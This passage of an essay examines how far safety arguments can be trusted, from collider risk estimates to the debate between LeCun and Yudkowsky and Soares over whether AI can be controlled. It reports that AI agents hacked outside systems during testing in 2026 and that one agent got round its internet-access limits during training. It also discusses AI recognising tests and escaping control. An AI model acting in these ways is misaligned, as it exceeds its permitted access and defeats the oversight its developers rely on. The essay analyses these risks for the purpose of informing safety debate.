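| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure the experts calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Repeating the calculation with more precise data would not reduce it much. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the risks of physics experiments. With the flaw rates in the table, even that figure would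 leave a total risk of about one in a million.

One flawed argument in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if readers checked every paper as closely as they check those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though they know lives depend on them. Physicists may well be more careful, but their calculations are also longer and more complicated.

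Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York, opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

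The argument from the Earth's survival had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that people can observe only an Earth that has survived. Even if such disasters were common, the few remaining observers would all live on planets that had escaped, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this by using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

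This history supports Ord and colleagues on the chance of a flaw, but the flawed argument's conclusion was true, or at least held up after the correction. If most flawed safety arguments are like that, the chance of disaster given a flaw may be far below one in 1,000, and the total risk may be close to what the experts calculated. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

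Ord and colleagues try to show how low the chance of disaster would need to be if a safety argument were flawed. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some critics feared would create a black hole. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk of destroying the planet would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought this figure was too low to assume without further argument.

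Doubt about an argument might lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it. But when experts claim that a risk is one in a billion, the true risk can hardly be lower than their figure and could be much higher. One could also object that the formula would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove any action completely safe. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so.

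They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their method was wrong and that readers should accept the experts' figure, a one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

Experts can lower the total risk by making separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster would then be one in 1,000, the possibility that both arguments are flawed adds one in a billion to the total. Physicists used this approach for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued first that any black hole would decay almost at once. They then argued that a stable one would keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous examples in nature. Finally,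 they argued that even a stable, uncharged black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Having several arguments that a technology is safe helps less if a single error, such as a mistaken theory, could undermine them all, just as backup pumps in a reactor help less if one fault can disable them all. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that experts use different theories where they can, and that a separate team try to prove that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the same reasoning correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents, where such accidents exist.

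### Jet engines and artificial intelligence

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared artificial intelligence with jet engines in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He was replying to people such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that an AI system far more capable than people would escape its makers' control as soon as they got it slightly wrong.

LeCun thought this was like imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put 1,000 people on it without testing it, and hope it did not explode. Airliners became extremely safe, he said, through decades of "fine tuning and careful engineering". Anyone can imagine how a jet engine might fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He expected engineers to make AI safe by building fixed objectives into it, so that it could not produce an output that violated them. He also said nobody yet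 had a good design for a superintelligent system.

In an inserted note, TIME's editors correctly pointed out that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that made aviation safe. Some of the refinement LeCun had in mind took place before passengers boarded, but much of it followed crashes.

LeCun could accept the note, however, and reply that flying became so much safer, and brought so many benefits, that the process was worthwhile. The editors did not mention a more serious weakness in his comparison. After every airliner crash, other people were still able to study it, and the comparison holds for AI only if the same will be true of its failures.

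In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers will eventually build an AI system able to overpower them. They argue that any method of controlling it must work the first time, because a system that had escaped control would not let its makers try again. They accept that developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, but developers will have tested the method only on systems that could not overpower them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods.

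Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the last safe system being a poor guide to the first dangerous one. One reason to take this seriously is that the bomb's designers expected lithium-7 to add little to the yield, but it added a great deal. Another is that an AI system might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, which a jet engine cannot do. But developers may be able to take steps small enough that each system closely resembles the one before. They may also find ways to contain a system that is stronger than they are in some respects but not in others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on either possibility, and the history of other machines cannot settle the question, because none of those machines could plan against its builders.

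In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but that this will take new conceptual breakthroughs. The French publication Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still did not think large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would lead to such machines. He expects AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time", and says that even when it solves problems better than they do, "we will still be their boss".

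If LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a new design, there may be more time to prepare, but experience with current systems will be less useful for controlling it. Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute his confidence that people will remain in charge. In the 2026 conversation, LeCun supports this view by comparing scientists and AI systems to supervisors and their doctoral students, though he acknowledges that students are supposed to become independent in the end.

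### The case for gradual release

Several AI companies defend a middle position. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that releasing gradually more capable systems is safer than developing a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. In its view, gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets the company discover misuse that its own staff would not have imagined. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described advanced AI as a continuous series of systems and said that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

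This resembles Waymo's expansion from city to city, and it suits harms that grow with the number of users or depend on how millions of people behave. But a company that earns money from each release has a reason to see the next step as small, and a company that stops to study a problem may lose customers to competitors that do not.

Gradual release also does not protect against failures that happen before release. An AI system that can act on computer networks may harm outsiders while its developers are still training or testing it, whereas the first trial of most machines endangered mainly the people who built them.

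### The incidents of 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Both companies investigated, tightened their controls and paused some of their training. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got round the limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that training run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

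People who share LeCun's view can point out that developers noticed these failures, found their causes and changed their methods within weeks or months. This took much less time than it did with boilers or X-rays, and the harm was limited. So far, AI developers have been able to learn by trial and error.

People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the same events, since the companies intended none of them. OpenAI strengthened its controls after July, but the September incident still happened, much as a second Comet crashed after BOAC had modified its fleet. A developer that keeps finding holes in its controls only after an incident has little basis for claiming that the next set will work the first time.

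Neither side has proved its case. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster from a system that can overpower its makers, and these systems could not, so surviving their failures is weak evidence that people would survive the failure of a much more capable one. But a series of correctable failures also does not show that a later failure will be impossible to correct. Developers might get better at control faster than the systems get better at escaping it. LeCun's expectation would become more believable if, over several generations of systems, the safeguards developed for one kept working on the next without major changes, and less believable if they repeatedly failed.

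Some developers have become more cautious. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. The same month, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing to train their most advanced systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators have long asked for something similar before allowing a company to load fuel into a reactor.

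This would move some of the safety work to before a developer makes a system more capable, and give outsiders something definite to examine. But a safety case is an argument, so the formula of Ord and colleagues applies to it. If a developer calculated that a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but independent reviewers found serious mistakes in one safety case out of ten, a regulator would learn very little from the calculated figure. The regulator would learn more by asking what would happen if the case were wrong, and whether the developer could still stop the system.
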